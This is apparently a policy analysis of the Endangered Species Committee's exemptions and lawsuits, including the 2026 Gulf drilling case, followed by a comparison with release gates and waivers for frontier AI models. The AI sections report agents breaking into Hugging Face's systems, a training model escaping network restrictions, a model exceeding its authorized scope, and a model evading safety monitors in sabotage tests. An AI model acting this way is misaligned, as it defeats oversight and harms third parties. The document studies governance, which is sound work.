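Most lawsuits against a federal agency begin in a district court, and the challenger usually has six years to sue. Section 7(n) of the Act instead lets anyone ask a federal appeals court to review a committee decision "under subsection (h)", the part of section 7 that covers the findings and the vote. They must file within 90 days, in an appeals court whose region, or circuit, includes the project's location. The Congressional Research Service notes that the D.C. Circuit handles projects outside every circuit.

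The appeals court applies the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. According to Kranz, judges must set aside a committee decision that is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. They ask whether the committee followed the required steps and had reasonable grounds for its findings, not whether they would have voted the same way. They judge this from the record, which is the material the committee had before it. The ordinary route's findings, hearing and report give challengers many points to contest.

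### Portland Audubon and the White House

Ten environmental groups, led by the Portland Audubon Society, challenged the Oregon exemption in the Ninth Circuit in June 1992. They argued that the record was incomplete because White House officials had privately lobbied committee members. According to Judge Reinhardt's opinion in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), two news agencies had quoted anonymous officials eight days before the vote as saying that the White House had summoned at least three members and pressed them to approve the sales. The groups' lawyer, Victor Sher, then swore that his own sources in the administration had confirmed the reports.

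Sher named two members. John Knauss, who ran the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had allegedly met the President's domestic policy adviser, Clayton Yeutter, on April 28 and several times afterwards. William Reilly, who ran the EPA, had allegedly met Yeutter twice. Knauss voted for the exemption and Reilly against it. Sher's sources also said White House staff had commented, on the morning of the vote, on drafts of an amendment to the committee's decision, and that the pressure may have changed at least one member's vote, which would have been enough to decide the outcome.

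Nobody ever proved these claims. Secretary Lujan's spokesman confirmed one of the meetings but denied that anyone was telling members how to vote. In court, the government neither admitted nor denied the contacts but argued that they would have been legal.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed on February 10, 1993. The Administrative Procedure Act bans private contacts about the merits of a case when an agency acts like a court, meaning that it must decide a particular dispute on the record after offering a hearing. The judges held that the committee's procedure met these conditions. They also thought that private lobbying would defeat the purpose of open meetings and records, because the public could not answer arguments it had not heard.

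The government replied that the White House was not an outsider, since the President leads the executive branch and the committee's federal members serve in it. Reinhardt rejected this because Congress had given the decision to the committee, not the President. He also rejected the claim that the ban unconstitutionally limited the President's power to supervise his officials. Judge Goodwin agreed that the ban covered the officials involved, but he would not have ruled on the President personally because nobody had shown that President Bush contacted a member.

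The groups wanted to question officials and obtain documents themselves. The court refused, but it ordered the committee to hold a hearing before an administrative law judge on who had spoken to whom and what effect those conversations had. The judges saw no great urgency, because an injunction was already blocking the sales. BLM withdrew its request two months later, so the court never ruled on the groups' other objections.

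The 1993 ruling made it harder for a president to control an ordinary exemption vote in private, but it may do little to limit the national security route. It binds courts only in the Ninth Circuit, which doesn't include the Gulf. Its reasoning also depends on the hearing and the record, and the committee had neither in 2026. Reinhardt noted that under section 7(j) the Secretary of Defense can "decide the issue for the Committee". If so, a president who wanted an exemption could lobby the Secretary instead of the committee's members, and the ruling probably wouldn't prevent it.

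### How the Gulf exemption ended other lawsuits

The Center for Biological Diversity sued on March 18, 2026, to stop the committee from meeting. Government lawyers argued that the group was challenging a decision nobody had made yet, according to WTOP News' *Judge won’t block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026). On March 27, Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to issue a restraining order. He thought the announcement of a meeting was probably not a final decision that a court could review, and that he probably lacked jurisdiction anyway.

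The committee voted four days later. The Center amended its complaint the same day, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and a coalition represented by Earthjustice filed their own lawsuits over the next two days. All three cases were in the Washington district court, where Contreras had just expressed doubts about his jurisdiction.

Meanwhile, the exemption was ending older litigation over the 2025 biological opinion. The Louisiana court dropped its order that the National Marine Fisheries Service reconsider the opinion. In Maryland, Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the environmental groups' case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to resolve. Mondaq (2026) dates her ruling to June 25, but *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) dates it to June 24. Boardman ruled from the bench and had not yet published her reasons. The government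 had argued that the opinion lost its legal force once the committee exempted the program.

Secretary Hegseth had justified the exemption as protection from litigation, and it provided that protection in these two cases within three months. As a result, no court decided whether the new opinion had corrected the mistakes that led the Maryland court to cancel the previous one.

### Why the November lawsuits failed

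The Washington court dismissed the three challenges to the exemption itself on November 16, 20 and 23, holding each time that only an appeals court could hear the challenge. The first was apparently NRDC's, because it included a claim that the committee should have prepared an environmental impact statement. The second was the Center's, so the third would be the Earthjustice coalition's.

The dispute was about the words "under subsection (h)" in section 7(n). In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), NRDC argued that the committee had acted under section 7(j) instead. The members had ignored nearly all the requirements of subsection (h), and NRDC thought they couldn't choose their court by labeling the order a subsection (h) decision. NRDC said section 7(n) therefore didn't apply, so the case belonged in a district court under the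 normal rules.

The Justice Department's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) replied that section 7 contains only one kind of exemption. It argued that the Secretary of Defense's finding is a step towards that exemption, which the committee still grants under subsection (h). It added that NRDC's reading would give opponents six years to challenge a national security exemption, although Congress had allowed only 90 days to challenge other exemptions. The court agreed. dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reported the court's conclusion that Congress had created one type of exemption and "funneled challenges to those exemptions to the courts of appeals".

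The government's reading of section 7(n) is more workable, though NRDC had a point about consistency. If skipping the required steps took a decision out of subsection (h), the appeals courts could review an exemption only when the committee had mostly followed the rules. A challenger would also have to argue the merits to find out which court to sue in.

### Did the environmental groups miss their chance?

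NRDC had prepared for this result by filing what it called a "protective petition" in the D.C. Circuit on April 3, in case the district court turned out to be the wrong one. Oil and gas interests also filed petitions. Because opponents of the order had gone to more than one appeals court, a judicial panel picked one at random, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, and sent all the petitions there. NRDC asked the panel to reverse that decision, without success.

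The Fifth Circuit later dismissed the environmental groups' petitions at their request. Nossaman reports the withdrawals but gives no reason. One likely reason is that the petitions undermined the groups' position in Washington, where NRDC was arguing that section 7(n) didn't apply while pursuing a petition under it in the Fifth Circuit. The Justice Department had cited the parallel petition as a separate ground for dismissal, because a plaintiff generally can't pursue the same dispute in two courts at once. NRDC's attempt to leave the Fifth Circuit also suggests it didn't expect a sympathetic hearing there.

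Whatever the reason, withdrawing was very risky. Counting from the vote, the 90 days ended on June 29, 2026, so a new petition would be months late. The groups also can't easily say they had no warning. Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026) reported that the government raised its jurisdiction argument in the Center's case on May 18, six weeks before the deadline. The Center also tried to join the remaining Fifth Circuit case, but the judges refused.

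The groups' best remaining option is to appeal the November dismissals. They have 60 days from each ruling, so the deadlines fall between January 15 and January 22, 2027. If the D.C. Circuit decides that the district court has jurisdiction, the lawsuits can continue and the missed deadline won't matter.

If the D.C. Circuit agrees with the dismissals, the groups probably won't get their challenges heard. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1631, a court without jurisdiction can transfer a case to the right court, which then treats it as filed on the original date. All three groups challenged the exemption within the 90 days, so a transfer could in theory allow their cases to proceed. But the transfer must be in the interest of justice, and a group that gave up a timely petition in the right court would have trouble showing that.

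### The Fifth Circuit case about mitigation

The Fifth Circuit will hear argument on January 6, 2027, in the case the oil and gas interests brought. The question, according to Nossaman, is whether the committee can require mitigation measures as a condition of an exemption. In March, the committee added no mitigation measures of its own but ordered some existing protections to continue.

The wording of section 7(j) supports both sides. The committee "shall grant an exemption" whenever the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary, so the companies can argue that the committee cannot grant a more limited one. The government can answer that the clause requires an exemption without specifying its terms, and that the committee may define the exempted program to include the protections already in place.

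Nobody in this case has a reason to argue that the exemption is unlawful. The only parties are the companies' side, the federal government and the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group that has joined the case. A victory for the companies could leave the whales with less protection than the committee's order gave them. A victory for the government would help keep the existing measures but wouldn't require the committee to add any.

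The case may also affect the environmental groups' appeals. The Fifth Circuit has to confirm that it has jurisdiction before it can rule on mitigation. If it relies on section 7(n) for that, its ruling would support the Washington court's view of where challenges should be brought, although the D.C. Circuit wouldn't have to follow that ruling.

### What could a court do about a national security exemption?

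If a challenger filed in the right court on time and proved that the committee should have held a hearing and received a report, the court could cancel the exemption and order the committee to start over. But if the Secretary of Defense's finding still stood, the members would have to grant the exemption again. Kranz asks what remedy could be meaningful in that situation.

A procedural victory could still help, because the hearing would produce evidence the public could examine, and the Endangered Species Act would apply to the program in the meantime. Mondaq warns companies that losing the exemption could affect even decisions they had already made in reliance on it. Delay can also matter politically, since the Oregon exemption didn't survive a change of president. But a Secretary determined to have the exemption would eventually get it.

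To stop the exemption permanently, a challenger would have to get the finding itself overturned. The Justice Department accepts that opponents can challenge the finding as part of an appeals-court case against the committee's decision, but they may have little chance of winning. Kranz points out that judges often see no role for themselves in reviewing the executive branch's factual claims about national security, citing the D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision in *Lee v. Garland*. Judges also know less than the Defense Department about fuel supplies and military readiness, and section 7(j) gives them few standards for judging a finding.

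Critics could argue that the finding is a pretext, which would let judges reject it without deciding how much oil the military needs. They could cite a 2019 precedent in which the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the stated reason was contrived. In the Gulf case, the critics' evidence is that companies kept drilling throughout the litigation, as law professor Patrick Parenteau observed in CBS News' *Trump administration exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*. NRDC also argues that the exemption's real purpose was to avoid judicial scrutiny.

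Hegseth didn't hide this purpose, which makes a challenge difficult. A court could find his prediction of a shutdown exaggerated and still conclude that he believed it. Continued drilling can't disprove a claim about the future. A challenger would probably need internal documents showing that officials wanted the exemption for another reason and asked the Defense Department to supply a justification. Showing that the Interior Department raised the issue first isn't enough, because one department may legitimately warn another about a risk.

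A better argument may be that Hegseth misunderstood the law. Judges normally decide for themselves what a statute means, even when they defer to officials about facts. They could hold that an exemption isn't "necessary" merely because a court might one day enforce the Act against an important industry. Otherwise, the government could cite a lawsuit as the reason for ending it. The government would reply that Congress set no minimum level of risk and left the Secretary to judge what is necessary.

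No court has ruled on that question, and the November dismissals mean that the Gulf case might not produce a ruling. Congress could give judges a legal standard for testing future findings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could define "reasons of national security" or specify what a finding must be based on.

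## What gates stand before an AI release today, and who can waive them?

In the United States, the main gates before an advanced AI model is released are set by its developer in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks require which safeguards before release. The executives who apply the framework can usually waive it. State law adds duties to publish and report, and European regulators can order a model off the market. No US law appears to require government approval before release.

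### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. It also needs safeguards during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

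Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also report on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He can reject the group's advice or decide without it, but the company's board can reverse his decision. He also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms.

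The chief executive's powers include "accepting any residual risks", which makes this the simplest override in the framework. He doesn't have to make particular findings, and his decision doesn't expire. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, but doesn't specifically promise to disclose any objection from the advisory group. An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the framework sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because an executive who can decide what counts as sufficient rarely needs to break the rule openly.

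### When a rival releases without safeguards

The framework also contains a more formal override. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
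- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another. The argument against it is that the rival effectively sets the standard. If the rival kept weakening its safeguards, OpenAI could follow while staying slightly ahead, and each step might look harmless compared with what was already available. The clause also has no time limit, so if the rival withdrew its model, OpenAI would have no explicit duty to restore its old requirements.

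OpenAI may not need the clause, because the advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore tip an ordinary decision in favor of deployment, without OpenAI having to announce that it lowered its requirements.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to deal with the Critical threshold in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

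OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It was also dealing with an incident in July, when agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

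On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company began releasing it two days later, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws.

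It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only some work and continued the rest under new controls. The company could argue that it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that the necessary safeguards existed by the time it did. This reading is reasonable, but it lets a company avoid a halt by waiting to confirm that a model is Critical until it is ready to release it.

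There was also no detailed public standard for judging the result. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18. On September 28, after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework the company was still writing. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement for the 2025 document by early December.

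The evidence that OpenAI did publish was mixed. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra to make the release safe, and its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

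The framework doesn't explain how to weigh these results, and OpenAI didn't report the advisory group's recommendation in either of its September announcements. The gate partly worked, since it delayed Astra and restricted some uses. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgment that the remaining risk was low enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

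This is better evidence that a company's own gate can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch although no law required approval. But the scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in may have made it more cautious than usual. The executives who held the model back could also release it later without proving anything to an outside body.

OpenAI has since added gates at earlier stages. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outsiders can use it. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

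OpenAI has also interrupted training when its controls failed. On September 20, a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account. This halt was a gate on further development rather than release, but it matters because a powerful model can cause harm before the public has access to it.

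### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

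Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an official who led the rewrite wrote that people had easily gained the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for this.

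The perverse incentive is a real problem that any strict gate can create. But removing the duty to pause gives up a lot to solve it. Anthropic could have had an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have reduced the incentive without ending the duty.

Anthropic still has some duties to delay. If it has developed, or soon will develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such a model is generally one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that would come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress can remove the gate even if the model is as dangerous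 as before. The policy requires no separate vote or public finding at that point.

If all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, Anthropic must also match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it can't.

In ordinary cases, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They share the decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors.

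The procedure is stricter when Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve. If Anthropic believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk and relies even partly on this argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

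This makes the competitive argument harder to use than an ordinary claim of safety. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires more openness about a specific change, but it leaves the decision with the chief executive. Anthropic's safeguard depends on someone concluding that marginal risk played a "major role", and the people drafting the case could call that role minor. The board and the Trust are more independent than the executives, but they are still part of the company's governance.

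The main public record is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The company also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers' comments may arrive after Anthropic has decided.

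Anthropic can also change the gate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A new version can take effect the day it is published. Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026. Most made fairly small changes, and one gave the Trust more power. But no waiting period stops the company from rewriting a rule shortly before a release that would break it.

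### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Anthropic slowed down anyway in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced further precautions in an essay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can delay both training and release.

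Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the six-week delay. He considered it substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The episode is evidence that Anthropic may slow down without a binding pledge, and its policy had always left room for voluntary pauses. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, so such a pause gives competitors and the public little assurance about the next model.

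### What US law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

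The act therefore makes some company promises enforceable, but the developer decides what to promise and doesn't need the state's permission to release a model. It can also keep its legal commitments separate from its main safety policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies parts of its approach to the requirements of California and the European Union. Anthropic also addresses the California requirements separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than that policy and contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could depart from parts of its main policy without breaking its legal commitments.

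New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports rather than a license to release. State officials can still act after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

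On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The accord has had some effect, as OpenAI cited it when giving four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. They can publish what they find, which would make a bad release more embarrassing, but ITPro doesn't report that any of them can block a release.

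Amodei's November essay is further evidence that the United States has no general approval requirement. He asked for legislation that would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training where the risk was unacceptable, which he would hardly need to do if they already had that power. But Anthropic's position is more complicated than the essay suggests. A draft bill it had earlier shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that the bill set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model.

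### European law and Article 46

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power, mostly after a model is released. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need approval to put a model on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

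The Act has a more conventional gate for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing or critical infrastructure. Once the duties for these systems apply, a system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses it. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and in many cases the provider carries it out itself.

Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can let someone sell or use a specific system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authority needs a justified request, and its permission applies only in its own country and for a limited period while the assessment continues.

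The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 waives the need for a completed check but not the safety standard. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If a member state objects, or if the Commission thinks the permission unlawful, the Commission decides whether it was justified. The authority does not have to tell the public when it grants the permission.

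In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they get permission. They must still request permission without undue delay, and if it is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover the release of a general-purpose model as such. The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and nobody has to find that the exclusion is necessary in a particular case. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer can't escape the Act by pointing to military customers for a model it also sells to the public.

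### Waivers for government use

The US government's own gates control how agencies use AI, not whether companies may release it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires civilian agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and assessing its effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a specific use by finding in writing that the precaution would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary. The officer can later revoke the waiver, and must reconsider it if conditions change significantly.

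The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the required legal review.

In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy for the department added a much broader waiver. It created a board that can waive requirements that Congress did not write into law when they obstruct the adoption of AI. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board might also be able to waive the directive's review requirement, unless another rule protects it. A waiver limited to urgent need would then matter less, because officials could ask the board to remove the same requirement as a barrier to adopting AI.

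The table ranks these waivers by how much they require of the people who use them, though the exact order is a matter of judgment. None of them requires an adversarial public hearing like the one in the committee's ordinary process.

| Waiver, from cheapest to costliest | Who decides | Required finding | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Anthropic's duty to delay | Anthropic | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | No separate vote or announcement |
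| Accepting residual risk at OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Remaining risk is acceptable | Published reasoning for major releases; board can reverse |
| Defense Department barrier waiver | Special board | A non-statutory requirement obstructs AI adoption | Can't waive a statute |
| Civilian agency waiver under M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | A precaution would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Written finding, report and public summary |
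| Autonomous weapons waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | Legal review still required |
| OpenAI's rival clause | Chief executive or delegate | A rival released without comparable safeguards, and lowering OpenAI's would not meaningfully increase risk | Public acknowledgment; safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk case | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as executives | The risk is justified in light of other companies' models | Two further approvals and a published analysis |
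| EU Article 46 | National authority, subject to the Commission | Exceptional public need, and the system meets the Act's requirements | Time limit; assessment must still be completed |

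## Which features of the committee would carry over to AI, and which would not?

The committee's comparison of a project with its alternatives and its recorded votes would carry over to AI fairly well. Its timetable, fully public hearings and permanent exemptions would be much harder to use. The model also depends on a binding release gate, because developers who could ignore the gate would have no reason to apply for an exemption.

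The United States has no mandatory release gate for AI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration lacked the authority to make developers submit their most advanced models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary system instead. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system, and Just Security considers the lack of a mandate the order's main flaw.

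Even a mandatory review may not be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI models. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by being slow. Under the committee's ordinary process, a missed deadline doesn't result in an exemption. The rest of this section assumes that Congress has created a gate that can stop releases.

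### Why a strict rule might need an exit

The best argument for the committee is that it helped the Endangered Species Act survive. In 1978, according to des Rosiers, the proposals in Congress included eliminating section 7. He quotes the law professor Zygmunt Plater, who argued that the exemption procedure may have "actually strengthened the Act" because it added some flexibility but required a tough, high-level review before an exemption could be granted.

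The Act's defenders could again point to the procedure in October 1990, during the spotted owl dispute. Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon wanted the committee to meet immediately and consider the timber sales together instead of one by one. Senator Al Gore replied that Congress had intended exemptions as a last resort, after consultation, and the Senate rejected Packwood's amendment 62 to 34. Two members of the House wanted to repeal the Act. Such demands are easier to resist when the law already provides a way to handle a hard case.

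This history fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows what Congress would have done without a committee. The option of an exemption also didn't stop Congress from overriding the Act for the Tellico Dam and California's water pumps. It seems to have protected the general rule better than the result in any particular case.

A similar override process might have let Anthropic keep its commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards, and depart from it openly when it had to, instead of dropping it in February 2026. But this is a guess. A company can abandon a voluntary promise at any time, and may prefer that to proving its case before outsiders.

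An exemption process might also make evaluators more willing to report danger, because their finding wouldn't automatically end the project. The Endangered Species Act's record gives this idea little support, since the Fish and Wildlife Service made very few findings that a project would jeopardize a species in later years, even though exemptions were available.

### Do named officials take more responsibility?

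Committee members must vote in person, so the public knows who accepted the risk. It knows, for example, that the head of the EPA and Oregon's member opposed the timber exemption in 1992. When OpenAI's chief executive accepts a model's remaining risk, the company doesn't promise to disclose whether its safety advisers objected.

In an interview for Inside Climate News' *Why Trump’s ‘God Squad’ Is Not Like the God Squads Before It*, Patrick Parenteau described an exemption as a last resort, available only after every effort to avoid an extinction. Under the ordinary procedure, at least five officials must put their names to a similar claim. This could plausibly make them more careful, although three cases are too few to show that it does.

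Naming the officials who approve an exemption does much less to hold them accountable when they have no choice. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*, the committee met, voted and approved the Gulf exemption within 15 minutes. Six people signed the decision, but the law required them to grant the exemption. An AI panel would need the power to refuse an exemption before anyone could hold its members responsible for granting one.

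### Screening by ordeal

The committee's procedure is expensive and unpleasant, which may keep people with weak cases from applying. Economists call this kind of burden an ordeal. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples.

The theory comes from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982), which asks how a government can direct help to the people who need it most when it can't observe their needs. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units to one person and 10 to another. If the burden of applying is 11 units for each, only the first will apply, ending up 89 units better off, and the government won't have to investigate either of them.

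A restriction can even help the people it burdens. In another of their examples, the government wants to transfer money to a low earner, but a high earner might work less to claim it. Each person's utility is ln(*C*) + ln(10 − *E*), where *C* is consumption and *E* is effort, and the high earner's wage is twice the low earner's. If recipients can earn as much as they like, the largest transfer that won't tempt the high earner is 1.25. If the government caps recipients' earnings at 3.6, which is less than the low earner would choose, posing as a low earner becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The low earner's utility then increases from 3.454 to 3.500.

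In the first example, both people face the same burden, which sorts them only because the benefit is worth more to one than to the other. In the second, the cap hurts a pretender more than it hurts the low earner. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions in general must burden impostors substantially more than they burden the intended recipients. An expensive exemption procedure probably would not sort AI developers in either way.

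A developer will apply when *pb* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *b* is the value of the release to the developer and *c* is the cost of applying. This calculation leaves out the public's gain or loss, so a high cost could deter a developer whose release deserves approval but would earn it little. If a hearing cost $20 million, a large company that expected $1 billion from a release would apply even with a 10 percent chance of success, because its expected gain would be $100 million. A small laboratory with a model that detects disease outbreaks might not apply even if it was certain to win, because the model would earn it only $15 million.

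Making the procedure harsher may not help either. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment on a cash-transfer program in Indonesia, found that ordeals can lead people to sort themselves, but that a slightly heavier burden deterred rich and poor applicants in roughly equal proportions. The researchers estimated that only a dramatic increase, such as tripling the wait to nine hours or more, would detectably improve targeting. Families seeking cash are very different from AI companies, so the study is only a reason not to assume that a harsher procedure screens better.

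The best reply is that a hearing produces evidence as well as imposing a burden, and a weak case is less likely to win if the judge is competent. Some of the burdens are also heavier for a developer with something to hide. Publishing test results and letting opponents question the engineers would take an honest company some time and perhaps expose trade secrets, but a misleading company could lose its case as a result. A procedure that reveals more would therefore probably screen better than one that is merely longer or more expensive.

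The burden of applying for an exemption cannot screen applicants when the government starts the process itself. The government did so in the Gulf case, so no company had to decide whether an exemption was worth the trouble. Harvard EELP's *The ‘God Squad’s’ Unprecedented National Security Exemption* describes the decision as one that "nobody wanted".

### Speed

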